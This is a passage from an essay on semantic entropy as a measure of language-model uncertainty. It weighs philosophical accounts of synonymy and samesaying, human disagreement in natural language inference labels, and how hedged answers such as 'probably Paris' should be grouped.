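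Suppose that "lawyer" and "attorney" are synonyms, as in the version of Mates's argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*. Then the following sentences are isomorphic:

- Nobody doubts that anyone who thinks that lawyers are rich thinks that lawyers are rich.
- Nobody doubts that anyone who thinks that lawyers are rich thinks that attorneys are rich.

The sentence that repeats "lawyers" is presumably true, but the one that ends with "attorneys" is false, because some philosophers do doubt it. They point out that a person might think "attorney" means a law student. Even if they are wrong, their doubt makes the sentence false. Since the swap turns a truth into a falsehood, the two sentences cannot mean the same thing, although they pass Carnap's test.

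This argument applies to any pair of supposed synonyms that someone doubts are interchangeable. Either there are no exact synonyms, or substitution inside reports of belief is too strict a test. Church and the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars defended synonymy by distinguishing the reporter's use of a word from the use that the reporter attributes to someone else. On their view, a person who thinks that attorneys are law students is using the word differently, and that shouldn't affect what it means when we use it. This reply seems sensible, but it assumes that we can tell an odd belief about attorneys from an odd meaning for "attorney".

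### Saying the same thing as someone else

Donald Davidson, in *On Saying That* (1968), doubted that there is always a fact to settle that question. Suppose someone says, "There's a hippopotamus in the refrigerator," and then explains that it is roundish, has a wrinkled skin and pleasant juice, and costs a dime. By the end of the explanation, it would be better to translate "hippopotamus" as "orange". Partway through, though, we could say either that the speaker means what we mean by the word and has strange beliefs about hippopotamuses, or that the speaker has ordinary beliefs and uses the word strangely. Davidson thinks more information would not always settle which is right. He takes this from Quine's thesis of the indeterminacy of translation, according to which different schemes for translating a speaker can fit all the evidence equally well, yet give the same utterance translations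 that differ in meaning.

Davidson nevertheless thinks that we can correctly report what other people say. On his analysis, "Galileo said that the earth moves" consists of two utterances, "Galileo said that" and "The earth moves". The word "that" points to the second utterance. The report is true if some utterance of Galileo's, in any language, makes Galileo and the reporter "samesayers". Davidson does not define samesaying, but treats it as a judgement that speakers already know how to make about particular utterances on particular occasions. Because of indeterminacy, he accepts that reports with different meanings may all be correct reports of the same utterance.

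This is closer than Carnap's comparison of sentences to what a grouping program does. The program also compares particular utterances, which are replies to a known question. It only has to decide whether two replies match, and needs no list of meanings to assign them to.

Most philosophers treated samesaying as translation, so a report had to have the same content as the original. Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore (1997), in *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning*, showed that ordinary reports are much looser. Someone who says "I bought a pair of Bruno Magli shoes and then I ate lunch" has said that they bought a pair of Bruno Magli shoes. If Bill Clinton describes an economic programme at length, a journalist may truly report that Clinton said he would cut taxes, even if he never used those words. If a professor asked whether Alice passed her exam replies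 "I didn't fail any students", the professor has said that Alice passed.

A report can also match the original in meaning and still be wrong. Suppose a teacher, Benson, says, "A fortnight is two weeks." If "fortnight" and "two weeks" mean the same, then "Benson said that two weeks are two weeks" has the same content as Benson's remark. But that report would be a bad answer to someone who asks what Benson taught today. Cappelen and Lepore conclude that whether two utterances say the same thing often depends on the occasion and the audience, and that no theory of meaning can settle the question in advance. They compare the ability to make such judgements with the ability to judge similarity.

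Others tried to save the connection between meaning and saying by narrowing it. *Semantic theory and indirect speech* (1998) limits it to what a literal utterance literally says. Cappelen and Lepore had already held that in ordinary English, "Was that literally what he said?" is usually a request for the exact words. *What is meant by 'what is said'?* limits the connection to saying in roughly Grice's sense, which leaves out what a speaker merely implies. Cresswell (2000), in *How Do We Know What Galileo Said?*, treats samesaying as a matter of pragmatics (how people use sentences in context), not semantics.

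The narrower notion isn't obviously better for grouping answers. If the question is "Did Alice pass?", then "Yes" and "I didn't fail any students" should go together, although their literal contents differ. But without limits, loose samesaying is not transitive. "You bought shoes" and "You ate lunch" are both fair reports of the remark about the shoes and the lunch, but they don't say the same thing as each other. A program that used loose samesaying would have the same problem with the order of answers as in the example of "Paris", "France" and "Lyon".

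### Synonymy and two-way entailment

Kuhn and colleagues have their program test whether two answers entail each other, and they use "entail" to mean "logically imply". This avoids most of the difficulties with words like "bachelor", because it compares whole answers by what follows from them. But mutual entailment is a different relation from synonymy, and in some cases it gives absurd results.

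In the strict logical sense of entailment, all necessary truths entail one another. "Seven is a prime number" cannot be false, and neither can "There are infinitely many primes", so one cannot be true while the other is false. They pass the test of two-way entailment even though they are about different things.

Necessary falsehoods pass the test too, and this matters more for a measure of error. Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 6 and answers "102" four times, "112" three times and "92" three times. Neither "17 × 6 = 112" nor "17 × 6 = 92" is true in any situation, so there is no situation in which one is true and the other false. Each therefore entails the other, and strict logic puts all six wrong answers in one group. The entropy is then 0.67, whereas sorting by number would give 1.09. If the model gave ten different wrong answers, strict logic would put them all in one group and the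 entropy would be 0, whereas sorting by number would give 2.30, the highest possible value for ten answers.

The same problem affects arithmetic word problems, one of the five question sets in the *Nature* study. If a question states that Tom has five apples and eats two, then "four are left" and "one is left" both contradict it. The program's input combines the question with each answer, so in strict logic it would be comparing two contradictions and would have to classify them as equivalent.

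In practice, programs rarely make this mistake, because they don't judge entailment by strict logic. A person labelling training data would call "112" and "92" contradictory, and an NLI model trained on such labels would probably do the same. In strict logic, two impossible answers both entail and contradict each other, but the model has to pick one label. So the method needs the looser, everyday sense of entailment to group answers sensibly, even though its definition mentions logical implication. This looser sense isn't guaranteed to be transitive, as the penguin example showed.

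The trouble extends beyond mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam pointed out in the 1970s that "Water is H₂O" may be necessarily true although nobody could know it without investigation. If so, "The glass contains water" and "The glass contains H₂O" are true in the same possible situations, yet a person could believe one and doubt the other. Philosophers still disagree about such cases. Timothy Williamson has defended the view that what a sentence says is the set of possible situations in which it is true. Berto (2025) argues against this view in *Saying the Same Thing*, claiming that one can produce any number of sentences that are true in the same situations but say different things.

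Carnap's test, by contrast, is too strict. "Anna is taller than Ben" and "Ben is shorter than Anna" are not intensionally isomorphic, because "taller" and "shorter" differ in meaning and the names appear in the opposite order. Yet anyone who asked which of them is taller would count these as the same answer. Goodman's test is even stricter. A program that used it would separate all answers with different wording, so its score would be plain entropy over words, which semantic entropy was meant to replace.

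| Question | Two answers | Strict two-way entailment | Intensional isomorphism | Sensible grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is her job? | "She is a lawyer", "She is an attorney" | Same | Same | Same |
| Who is taller? | "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is shorter than Anna" | Same | Different | Same |
| What is in the glass? | "Water", "H₂O" | Same | Different | Same |
| What is 17 × 6? | "112", "92" | Same | Different | Different |

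Neither relation gives the sensible grouping in every row. Berto and Hornischer (2023) describe a similar tension in *Cognitive synonymy*. They call two sentences cognitive synonyms for a person if they play the same role in that person's mental life. This relation must be finer than logical equivalence, but not so fine that every sentence is synonymous only with itself. They also argue that it may not be transitive, because each sentence in a series can be a synonym of its neighbours even though the first and last are not synonyms.

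### What this means for a program that groups answers

Kuhn and colleagues reply to these objections only in the footnote where they set aside many disputes over meaning for a particular model and use. They add that comparisons between very different models and contexts call for care. This reply answers some of the objections better than others.

Using a program to test for entailment works well against Quine's circle. Quine showed how hard it is to tell apart what follows from the meanings of words and what follows from facts about the world, but the program never has to make that distinction. The competition that set the working standard for entailment explicitly allowed common background knowledge, so "Paris" entails "France" for the score, whether that is a matter of meaning or of geography. The program also doesn't need a definition of synonymy if people can agree on enough new cases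 to check it against. Grice and Strawson appealed to this kind of agreement, and Kuhn and colleagues relied on something like it when they compared the program with their own labels.

When meaning and fact aren't separated, the equivalence judgement depends on the judge's knowledge. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, and answers "Mark Twain" on some runs and "Samuel Clemens" on others. A judge will merge the answers if it recognises that both names refer to the same man. Otherwise it will split them and report uncertainty about the author where the model had none. A more knowledgeable judge would help avoid this error, but no theory of meaning would.

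Indeterminacy of translation is even less of a problem, as long as the answers come from one model. Entropy depends only on the sizes of the groups, not on what each group means. If an interpreter decided that a model used "Lyon" for Paris and "Paris" for Lyon throughout, the labels on the groups would change but the score would stay the same. This assumes that the model uses its words the same way on every run. In Britain the first floor is one level above the ground, while in the United States it is usually the ground floor. A model trained on both British and American texts might say "the first floor" on two runs and mean different floors, and a program given only those words will put both answers in the same group.

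Interpretation also matters when someone marks the answers right or wrong. Swapping the interpretations of "Paris" and "Lyon" doesn't change the entropy, but it reverses the marks on those answers, so it can change the AUROC.

Mates's argument concerns reports of belief, so it applies to only a few kinds of question. One is a question about what someone believed, such as "Where did Columbus believe he had landed?" "The Bahamas" and "the island where he had landed" may refer to the same place without describing his belief equally well. Another is a question about what a word means. If a model is asked what "fortnight" means, answering "a fortnight" wouldn't explain the word as "two weeks" would, even if the two expressions are perfect synonyms. Ordinary trivia questions seldom raise these problems.

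Goodman's conclusion is harder to set aside. If likeness of meaning comes in degrees, a program that sorts answers into groups has to decide how much likeness is enough, and "alike enough" is not transitive. Kuhn and colleagues introduce sameness of meaning as an equivalence relation, which is transitive by definition, and infer that the program may compare each new answer with a single member of a group. That inference needs an argument, because whether a given judge's decisions are transitive is a factual question, even for someone who declines to choose between theories of meaning. One could check by comparing every pair of answers.

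For many questions, the judge can group answers without a theory of meaning. If a question asks for a city, the judge can group answers by which city they name. Naming the same city is a transitive relation, because being the same city is. The same goes for people, dates and quantities, as long as each answer picks out exactly one. This is probably why Kuhn and colleagues found their matches so clear-cut on trivia questions. Lee and colleagues give their judge a similar rule, which is to group answers that name the same entity, fact, number or date. The method doesn't extend to requests for advice or explanations, where there is no list of things for the answers to name.

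Cappelen and Lepore's examples suggest that what counts as saying the same thing depends on the occasion. The footnote partly allows for this by mentioning a specific use, but limiting the score to one use helps only if someone says what the use is and which differences matter for it. A pharmacist filling a prescription needs lisinopril and enalapril in separate groups, while a student learning which class of drug treats high blood pressure may not. An NLI model isn't given either purpose, and applies whatever standard it learned from its training labels.

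The footnote's warning about comparisons also applies here. Suppose two models are equally sure of their answers, but one replies in single words and the other varies between single words and long sentences. The NLI comparison that Hoche and colleagues tested often failed to match correct answers of unequal length, so it would tend to split the second model's answers into more groups and give that model a higher entropy because of its style. A hospital that used the score to choose between the two models could then choose the terser one.

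## Do people agree about what follows from what?

An NLI model learns its standard of entailment from people's labels, so if people apply different standards, the model has no single standard to learn. Several studies since 2019 have found that people agree about most simple inferences but disagree about a substantial minority, and that much of this disagreement remains after researchers remove careless answers. Short factual answers probably cause less disagreement than the sentences in these studies, but two-way entailment requires two judgements instead of one, which gives people more chances to disagree.

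In one pair from MultiNLI, a speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, is not large enough, and says that "they squeezed about forty thousand people in there". Three people labelled the statement "It doesn't hold many people" as entailment, and two labelled it as contradiction. In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) explain that both labels are reasonable, since the speaker finds the place too small but 40,000 is a lot of people. The usual practice is to keep only the majority label, so this pair counts as entailment.

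### Slips or different readings?

Taking the majority answer makes sense if the minority made mistakes. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this assumption in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI collections and showed each pair to 50 people online, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was, given the first, from definitely false (−50) to definitely true (50). After removing unreliable raters and adjusting for differences in how people used the slider, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

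People's ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve if the pair has one right answer and they differ only in how accurately they judge it, but two humps if they read the pair in two ways. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings, fitted a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several curves to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ten. A second hump that arose by chance would not improve these predictions, but the mixture rarely did worse than the single curve and often did better. Most pairs showed one consensus, but for 20% of pairs a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight. In one of the pairs with two humps, the answer depended on whether swatting something is always forceful.

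Raters disagreed more when they saw more context. They had previously seen only isolated sentences, so to test whether the missing context caused the disagreement, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took sentences from Wikipedia, replaced one word in each with a related word, and asked whether the new sentence followed from the original. Raters saw either the two words, the two sentences, or a full paragraph and the new sentence. The average variance of the ratings was 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are also more tiring, which could explain part of the increase. But tiredness should scatter the ratings at random, and the evidence for a second hump was also stronger with sentences and paragraphs than with single words.

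Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, used more people and kept the three standard labels. Their collection, ChaosNLI, has 100 labels for each of 3,113 pairs from MultiNLI and SNLI, an older collection based on photo captions. They chose pairs on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed, about 15% of the pairs in the sets they drew from. To keep out careless workers, they first gave everyone a test of five easy pairs, which about 40% failed. They also mixed easy pairs into the main task and blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%.

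With 100 labels per pair, the most common label differed from the old majority for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. In some cases the old label was an accident of asking only five people. Three of the original five had said that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. In other cases more labels did not produce a majority. Given a caption about a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise, 50 people chose entailment and 50 chose neutral for the statement that the person is falling to safety.

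The splits are also repeatable. When Nie and colleagues had a separate group of 100 people label some of the pairs, the new labels had nearly the same spread as the old ones, but the most common label differed between the two groups for 6% of the SNLI pairs and 14% of the MultiNLI pairs. Agreement is much higher on ordinary pairs. In a pilot with 100 SNLI pairs on which the original five annotators had agreed, the average entropy of the new labels was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the SNLI pairs in ChaosNLI.

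Screening and repetition can't rule out a mistake that many people share. In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) looked for mistakes by asking annotators to reconsider their labels. Four people labelled 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for every label they chose. At least a month later, they judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it. A label on a pair counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejected their own reason.

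In one example, the text says a newspaper preprint might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and four annotators judged whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One chose entailment, apparently after misreading cents as dollars, and another chose contradiction. Both later rejected their own reasons. The other two chose neutral because the text gives no maximum price, and they stood by that.

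By this definition, 129 of the 878 labels (about 15%) were errors, counting each label once per pair. Removing these errors raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, from 0.35 to 0.50. The pairs still had 1.50 labels on average, down from 1.76. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues instead kept a label only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted its reasons, alpha rose to 0.69 and the average fell to 1.28 labels.

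Some of that improvement comes from the method, since removing unpopular labels usually raises agreement. The annotators had also read one another's reasons by then, so some may have given up a defensible reading because the others disagreed. On the other hand, the test misses any mistake that an annotator made twice. The 15% is therefore a rough estimate, but it suggests that mistakes account for a minority of the differing labels on these difficult pairs.

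### Why people split

Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI, plus 60 on which the original five annotators had not reached a majority. They sorted the likely reasons for disagreement into ten categories, six of which are in the table.

| Reason | First text → statement | Entailment, neutral, contradiction (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear word meaning | Technological advances come in waves → Advances in electronics come in waves | 82, 17, 1 |
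| Likely but not certain | Sir James nodded when someone called it absurd → Sir James thinks it's absurd | 63, 35, 2 |
| Unclear reference | Nur Jahan's father was Mughal Prime Minister → Her husband was Mughal Prime Minister | 24, 45, 31 |
| Unclear time | People cannot restrict a product's release date after issue → They cannot restrict it | 90, 8, 2 |
| Small addition | 58% of the beds lie empty → 58% of the beds are empty, said the report | 97, 3, 0 |
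| Overlapping words | It sounds convincing in the mouths of the townsfolk → The townsfolk think it sounds convincing | 68, 27, 5 |

The other four categories cover implicatures (what a speaker suggests without stating it), presuppositions, typing errors and fragments, and statements that are really questions. In the larger of two annotation rounds, likely but uncertain inferences were the only reason for 29% of the pairs, and unclear word meanings were the only reason for 17%.

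Jiang and de Marneffe say the same split can arise in two ways. The annotators may all think it about equally likely that Sir James agrees, and differ only over whether that is likely enough to count as entailment. Or they may interpret the sentence differently, each with full confidence. In the example about the product, the answer depends on whether "they cannot restrict it" refers to the time before or after the release. A split of 60 to 40 therefore doesn't mean that each person is 60% sure.

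In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked annotators to explain their labels. At least ten people judged each of the 122 MultiNLI pairs in their dataset, LiveNLI. Annotators could choose several labels if they were unsure, but 83% of responses contained only one, which suggests that most of the variation comes from differences between people. The evidence isn't conclusive, because "neutral" meant that the statement could be either true or false, so an unsure person could express doubt with that label alone. Still, 53% of the responses were a clear entailment or contradiction.

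The reasons mostly fitted the earlier categories, but Jiang and colleagues also found that in 28 of the 122 pairs, people judged different parts of the same statement. For example, one statement was that a commentator had a very large following among pundits because of his stance on air strikes. Some annotators judged whether he had a large following, and others whether his stance was the reason for it. In another pair, a metaphor in the text is called a simile in the statement. Three annotators highlighted just those two words but each chose a different label, because they disagreed about how metaphors and similes are related.

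People can also give the same reason for different labels. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the reasons in LiveNLI and the Weber-Genzel collection into eight types of reasoning. In one example, the text mentions an author's hunches about what can go wrong in management, and the statement is that the hunches were unrealistic. Two annotators pointed out that the text does not say so, but they used the labels differently. One concluded that the statement could be true or false, and the other that it was false.

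It was more common for annotators to choose the same label for different types of reasons. In the Weber-Genzel collection, when all four annotators chose the same label, any two of their reasons were of the same type only 76% of the time. For four frequent annotators in LiveNLI, the figure was 62%. Hong and colleagues also found that annotators had personal habits. In the Weber-Genzel collection, the share of neutral labels ranged from 44% for one annotator to nearly 60% for another. A collection labelled by a few people will reflect such habits, and so may a model trained on it.

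### Would stricter logic or more evidence help?

Logical words might cause some of the disagreement. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" does not entail "No animals bark". If readers lose track of these patterns, they should disagree more about sentences with words like "no", "every" and "most". *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) tested this on the 3,113 ChaosNLI pairs, using a program that marks such words.

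Statements with these logical words caused slightly more disagreement, but sorting statements this way explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in entropy between pairs. A model that used more detailed features of both sentences explained 5%. Errors by the program could account for much of the difference, and the result may not hold for pairs on which people usually agree. Choi also found no sign that sentences with such words led to more errors in the Weber-Genzel collection. So rewriting answers in a tidier logical form would probably remove little of the disagreement.

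More evidence doesn't reliably increase agreement either. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026, *In the Eye of the Beholder*) took 225 SNLI pairs originally labelled neutral and had the same five people judge each statement twice, first against the caption and then against the photo it described. The average entropy of their judgments was 0.47 with captions and 0.54 with photos, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85, since photos can settle what a caption leaves open but also contain new details for people to interpret differently.

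The annotators also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For captions, the average rating was 5.4 when all five agreed and 4.7 when they split three to two. People were somewhat less sure about contested pairs, but many were still confident. This fits the LiveNLI finding that people often hold definite but different views.

### Do language models reproduce the spread?

An NLI model gives a probability to each of its three labels. If those probabilities matched the shares of people who would choose each label, a program could at least use them to detect contested judgements. In older models, they did not match. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that BERT sometimes gave one label a high probability when people disagreed, and spread the probability across labels when people agreed. Nie and colleagues tested nine models of the same generation, and on the MultiNLI pairs none came closer to the human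 shares than a rule that gives each label a probability of one third.

Newer models reason in writing before they answer, which might help them consider several readings. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of seven open models before and after reasoning, on three parts of ChaosNLI. The third part, which the figures above leave out, asks which of two events better explains a story. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the human shares in 19 of 21 cases, but on the MultiNLI pairs it made five of the seven models less accurate at predicting the most common human label.

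Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning that other models had written. The choice of reasoning text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy. But on the MultiNLI pairs, the choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched the human shares. The reasoning therefore largely determined which answer came out on top, while the probabilities of the other answers depended mostly on the model. All seven models are small by current standards, so the strongest models may do better.

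Another idea is to replace a group of people with a group of models. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models label the ChaosNLI pairs and compared the models' votes with the human shares. To express the result in human terms, they calculated how many randomly chosen human labels would do equally well. Suppose that people's labels for one pair have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The expected squared error of m random human labels is J/m, where

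J = 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54.

If the panel of models has a squared error of 0.18, it is worth 0.54/0.18 = 3 human labels.

Li and colleagues found, using averages over all pairs, that the 32 models were worth 2.3 human labels on MultiNLI and 3.8 on SNLI. They estimated that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to 2.4 and 4.0, because the models tend to make the same errors. The calculation uses one label from each model, so it doesn't show how well a single model's probabilities would do.

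Other recent results support this. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models' labels also vary less than people's on statements about mathematics. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 models that accept both images and text, and found that the models' uncertainty was only weakly related to people's. For text, the median correlation was about 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match.

The answers from a judge trained on majority labels are therefore much like those of one person with fixed opinions. The judge has to give one answer for the parachute pair, and half of the people would disagree with it. Running the same judge again won't reveal this disagreement if it gives the same answer each time. High accuracy on majority labels doesn't rule out the problem either, because a judge can match the majority on every pair without indicating which pairs people dispute.

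### Two judgements instead of one

Disagreement about entailment matters more when entailment must hold in both directions. Suppose that 80% of people accept that answer A entails answer B, and 80% accept that B entails A. The share who accept both is 80% if the same people reject both directions, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) if the two judgements are independent, and 60% if nobody rejects both.

If a fraction a of people accept one direction and a fraction b accept the other, the fraction who accept both is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. The following figures are for cases where a and b are equal.

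| Accept each direction | Accept both, at least | Accept both, if independent | Accept both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 80% | 60% | 64% | 80% |
| 70% | 40% | 49% | 70% |
| 60% | 20% | 36% | 60% |

A judge that follows the majority on whether each answer entails the other can merge answers that most people would keep apart. If 60% of people accept the entailment in each direction, the judge merges the answers, although as few as 20% may accept both directions. It is certain that most people accept both only if the two shares add up to more than 150%, for example when more than 75% accept each direction.

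The real share is probably higher than the figure that assumes independence, because some people accept entailment more readily than others. The habits that Hong and colleagues found suggest this too, since someone who often chooses neutral is likely to reject both directions. But if one answer adds a detail to the other, people who care about the detail will reject only one direction. None of these studies asked the same people about both directions, so we don't know how large the overlap is.

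People disagree somewhat even about clear cases. Jiang and de Marneffe found no reason for disagreement in 11 of their pairs, yet the most common label for those pairs received only 84% of the votes on average. If 84% of people accepted entailment in each direction, between 68% and 84% would accept both. Agreement should be higher for ordinary paraphrases, because those pairs came from a collection chosen for low agreement.

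Suppose a model gives answer A five times and answer B five times. Someone who accepts entailment in both directions puts all ten answers in one group, for a semantic entropy of 0. Anyone else makes two groups of five, for an entropy of 0.69. If 64% of people accept both directions, the average entropy across everyone is 0.36 × 0.69 = 0.25, but a judge that follows the majority reports 0. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend passing disagreement on to later steps instead of settling it early, and reporting the average would be one way to do that. This would require a good estimate of the 64%, which the models tested so far don't reliably provide.

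The looser rule for biographies has the opposite effect because it needs entailment in only one direction. If 80% of people accept the entailment in each direction, between 80% and 100% would accept it in at least one, or 96% if the judgements are independent.

### From captions to short answers

These percentages don't apply directly to semantic entropy, which compares answers to a question. SNLI consists of sentences about photos, and MultiNLI draws on sources such as fiction, letters and telephone conversations. Most of the studies also used pairs selected for disagreement. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski did not, so their 20% is more representative, but their pairs were not answers to a question either.

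Several causes of disagreement should matter less for short answers. Two replies to "What is the capital of France?" clearly refer to the same country. Judges also know from the question which part of an answer matters, so they are less likely to judge different parts, as people did with the commentator and the air strikes. A question should reduce disagreement even though paragraphs and photos did not in the studies of context, because it narrows what people have to decide, while a paragraph or photo adds facts for them to interpret. None of these experiments tested this, however.

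Other causes of disagreement will remain. A model asked whether a drug has side effects might answer "few" on one run and "some" on another, and people may disagree about whether the answers match, just as they disagreed about "many" for the stadium. Hedges like "probably" cause similar trouble because people interpret them differently.

Small additions may be the most serious problem, because two-way entailment is supposed to detect them. Yet 97 of 100 annotators ignored the words "said the report", although only 32 accepted an unsupported "American" and only 7 accepted "all year round" in a statement about renting windsurfing equipment. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people overlook additions that are not part of the main point, and warn that this makes NLI labels risky for testing whether two texts are paraphrases. For semantic entropy, overlooking an addition is harmless if it doesn't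 affect the answer. But a model trained on such labels may also ignore a phrase that a doctor or lawyer would consider essential.

Direct evidence on whether people agree about which answers say the same thing is more encouraging, but limited. The two people who reviewed GPT-4o's groupings for Xia and colleagues approved nearly all of them, and their approval rates imply that they gave the same verdict on at least 94%. By comparison, all five of Riedler and colleagues' annotators chose the same label for only 47% of the captions. But approving a finished grouping is easier than choosing a label independently. Two people who approved groupings at random, at the same high rates, would also agree about 94% of the time, so this agreement doesn't show that the reviewers would object to the same groupings.

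## Does "probably Paris" say the same as "Paris"?

Xia and colleagues used a judge instructed to ignore hedges, so it counted "I think it's Jupiter" as the same answer as "Jupiter", and reviewers approved its groupings. Another judge could reasonably count them as different answers. Philosophers disagree about whether a hedge is part of what a speaker says or a sign of how firmly the speaker is committed to it. For semantic entropy, ignoring hedges is usually better, because the score should measure how much answers differ, and a hedge expresses doubt within a single answer. Researchers then have to report that doubt separately, but models' hedges are not yet a reliable guide to it.

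### Two accounts of hedges

Suppose someone asks Ann for the capital of Australia and she answers, "Probably Sydney." The capital is Canberra. Did Ann say something false?

On what we can call the content account, "probably" is part of what she said. She said that Sydney is probably the capital, given what she knows, and that may well be true. On the commitment account, she said cautiously that the capital is Sydney, so she was wrong, though less badly than if she had left out "probably".

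Stephen Toulmin defended the commitment account in *Probability* (1950). He held that a speaker who calls something probable is guardedly committing to it. J. O. Urmson took a similar view of "I think" and "I suppose" in *Parenthetical Verbs* (1952). These phrases can move around a sentence, as in "I suppose your house is very old" and "Your house is, I suppose, very old". According to Urmson, speakers use them to show the listener how far to rely on the statement about the house, not to describe their own state of mind.

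This account doesn't explain why "probably" matters even when the speaker doesn't commit to the claim it modifies. In "If the capital is probably Sydney, we should fly there", the speaker has not committed to Sydney, even guardedly, but removing "probably" would change the advice. Peter Geach raised this kind of objection in *Assertion* (1965) against theories that explain a word only by what people do when they assert something with it. The objection works less well against "I think". In "If the capital is Sydney, I think, we should fly there", the phrase naturally applies to the advice as a whole.

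The content account also has a problem. A common version makes "It might not be raining" true if what the speaker knows doesn't rule out dry weather. "It's raining and it might not be raining" would then be true whenever it was raining without the speaker knowing, yet the sentence sounds contradictory. Seth Yalcin pointed out in *Epistemic Modals* (2007) that "Suppose it's raining and it might not be raining" sounds just as bad. Someone who supposes something isn't asserting it, so this counts against the reply that the original sentence sounds bad only because nobody should assert what they don't know.

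*Hedged Assertion* (2020), by Matthew Benton and Peter van Elswyk, examines how hedging affects a speaker's standing. Someone who answers "Sydney" presents themselves as knowing, so "How do you know?" is a fair reply, but it would be an odd reply to "Sydney, I think". This difference holds whichever account of content is right.

The commitment account therefore seems better for "I think", while the content account has a stronger case for "probably" and "possibly". Researchers who build test data often assume the commitment account without arguing for it. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a benchmark for bias against hedging in hiring, pairs hedged and confident versions of the same response. It treats them as equivalent because they contain the same facts and examples and differ only in how certain they sound.

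### What the grouping rules do with hedges

Under strict two-way entailment, "Paris" and "possibly Paris" belong in different groups. "Paris" entails "possibly Paris", because if the capital is Paris, nobody can know that it isn't. The reverse doesn't hold, because something can be possible for all we know and still be false. The looser rule for biographies requires only entailment in one direction and no contradiction, so it puts the two answers in the same group.

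On the content account, "It's Paris" doesn't strictly entail "It's probably Paris", because the available evidence may point to Lyon even though the capital is Paris. "It's probably Paris" doesn't entail "It's Paris" either, so both rules would separate the two answers under strict logic. In the everyday sense of entailment, someone who learns that the capital is Paris would also accept that it is probably Paris, so the looser rule merges them. In this sense, even two-way entailment can merge a strongly hedged answer with an unhedged one. The organisers of the 2005 competition counted very probable inferences as entailments, so a judge who follows their standard could infer "Paris" from "almost certainly Paris".

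On the commitment account none of this matters. The hedged answer and the plain answer have the same content, so each entails the other.

Assuming that the judge reads "possibly" as part of the content and applies each rule correctly, the rules give the following entropies.

| Ten sampled answers | Strict two-way entailment | Looser one-way rule | Instructions to ignore hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
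| Ten "Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten "possibly Paris" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Five "Paris", five "possibly Paris" | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Five "possibly Paris", five "possibly Lyon" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Real judges may not follow the table, because a hedge also makes an answer longer. The NLI comparison that Hoche and colleagues tested gave an average similarity of only 0.27 to pairs like "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which contain no hedge. If such a model treats "Paris" and "I think the capital is Paris" as different answers, the reason may be the extra words rather than the doubt they express.

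The comparison model that Hoche and colleagues trained as a replacement, by contrast, probably treats a hedged answer and an unhedged one as the same. They collected repeated answers to the same questions, had a language model mark each one right or wrong, and trained the comparison model to place two right answers close together and a right and a wrong answer far apart. They assume that all right answers to a question mean the same, whatever their length or phrasing. If the marking accepts "I think it's Paris" as right, the comparison model learns to ignore the hedge.

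Other judges receive no guidance about hedges. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) asks its judge whether two answers "give the same answer to the question" and merges them if the probability of "yes" is high enough. This wording is closer to the everyday idea of saying the same thing than to entailment. Most people would probably agree that "Paris" and "probably Paris" give the same answer to a question about a capital, but the prompt leaves that decision to the judge.

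### Doubt within an answer and variation between answers

The second row of the table shows a limit of semantic entropy that no grouping rule can remove. If a model answers "possibly Paris" ten times out of ten, its score is 0, the same as for a model that answers "Paris" every time, because semantic entropy measures only how much the answers vary.

This could become a bigger problem as models get better at expressing doubt. A model that is 70% confident in Paris and 30% confident in Lyon might answer "Paris" on seven of ten runs and "Lyon" on three, for an entropy of 0.61. Or it might answer "Probably Paris" on every run, for an entropy of 0. A single hedged answer gives the user more information, but semantic entropy makes the model look completely certain.

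Splitting hedged from plain answers doesn't fix this, and it mixes two kinds of variation. If we sort answers by both content and hedge, the total entropy is

H(content and hedge) = H(content) + Σ P(c) H(hedge | c),

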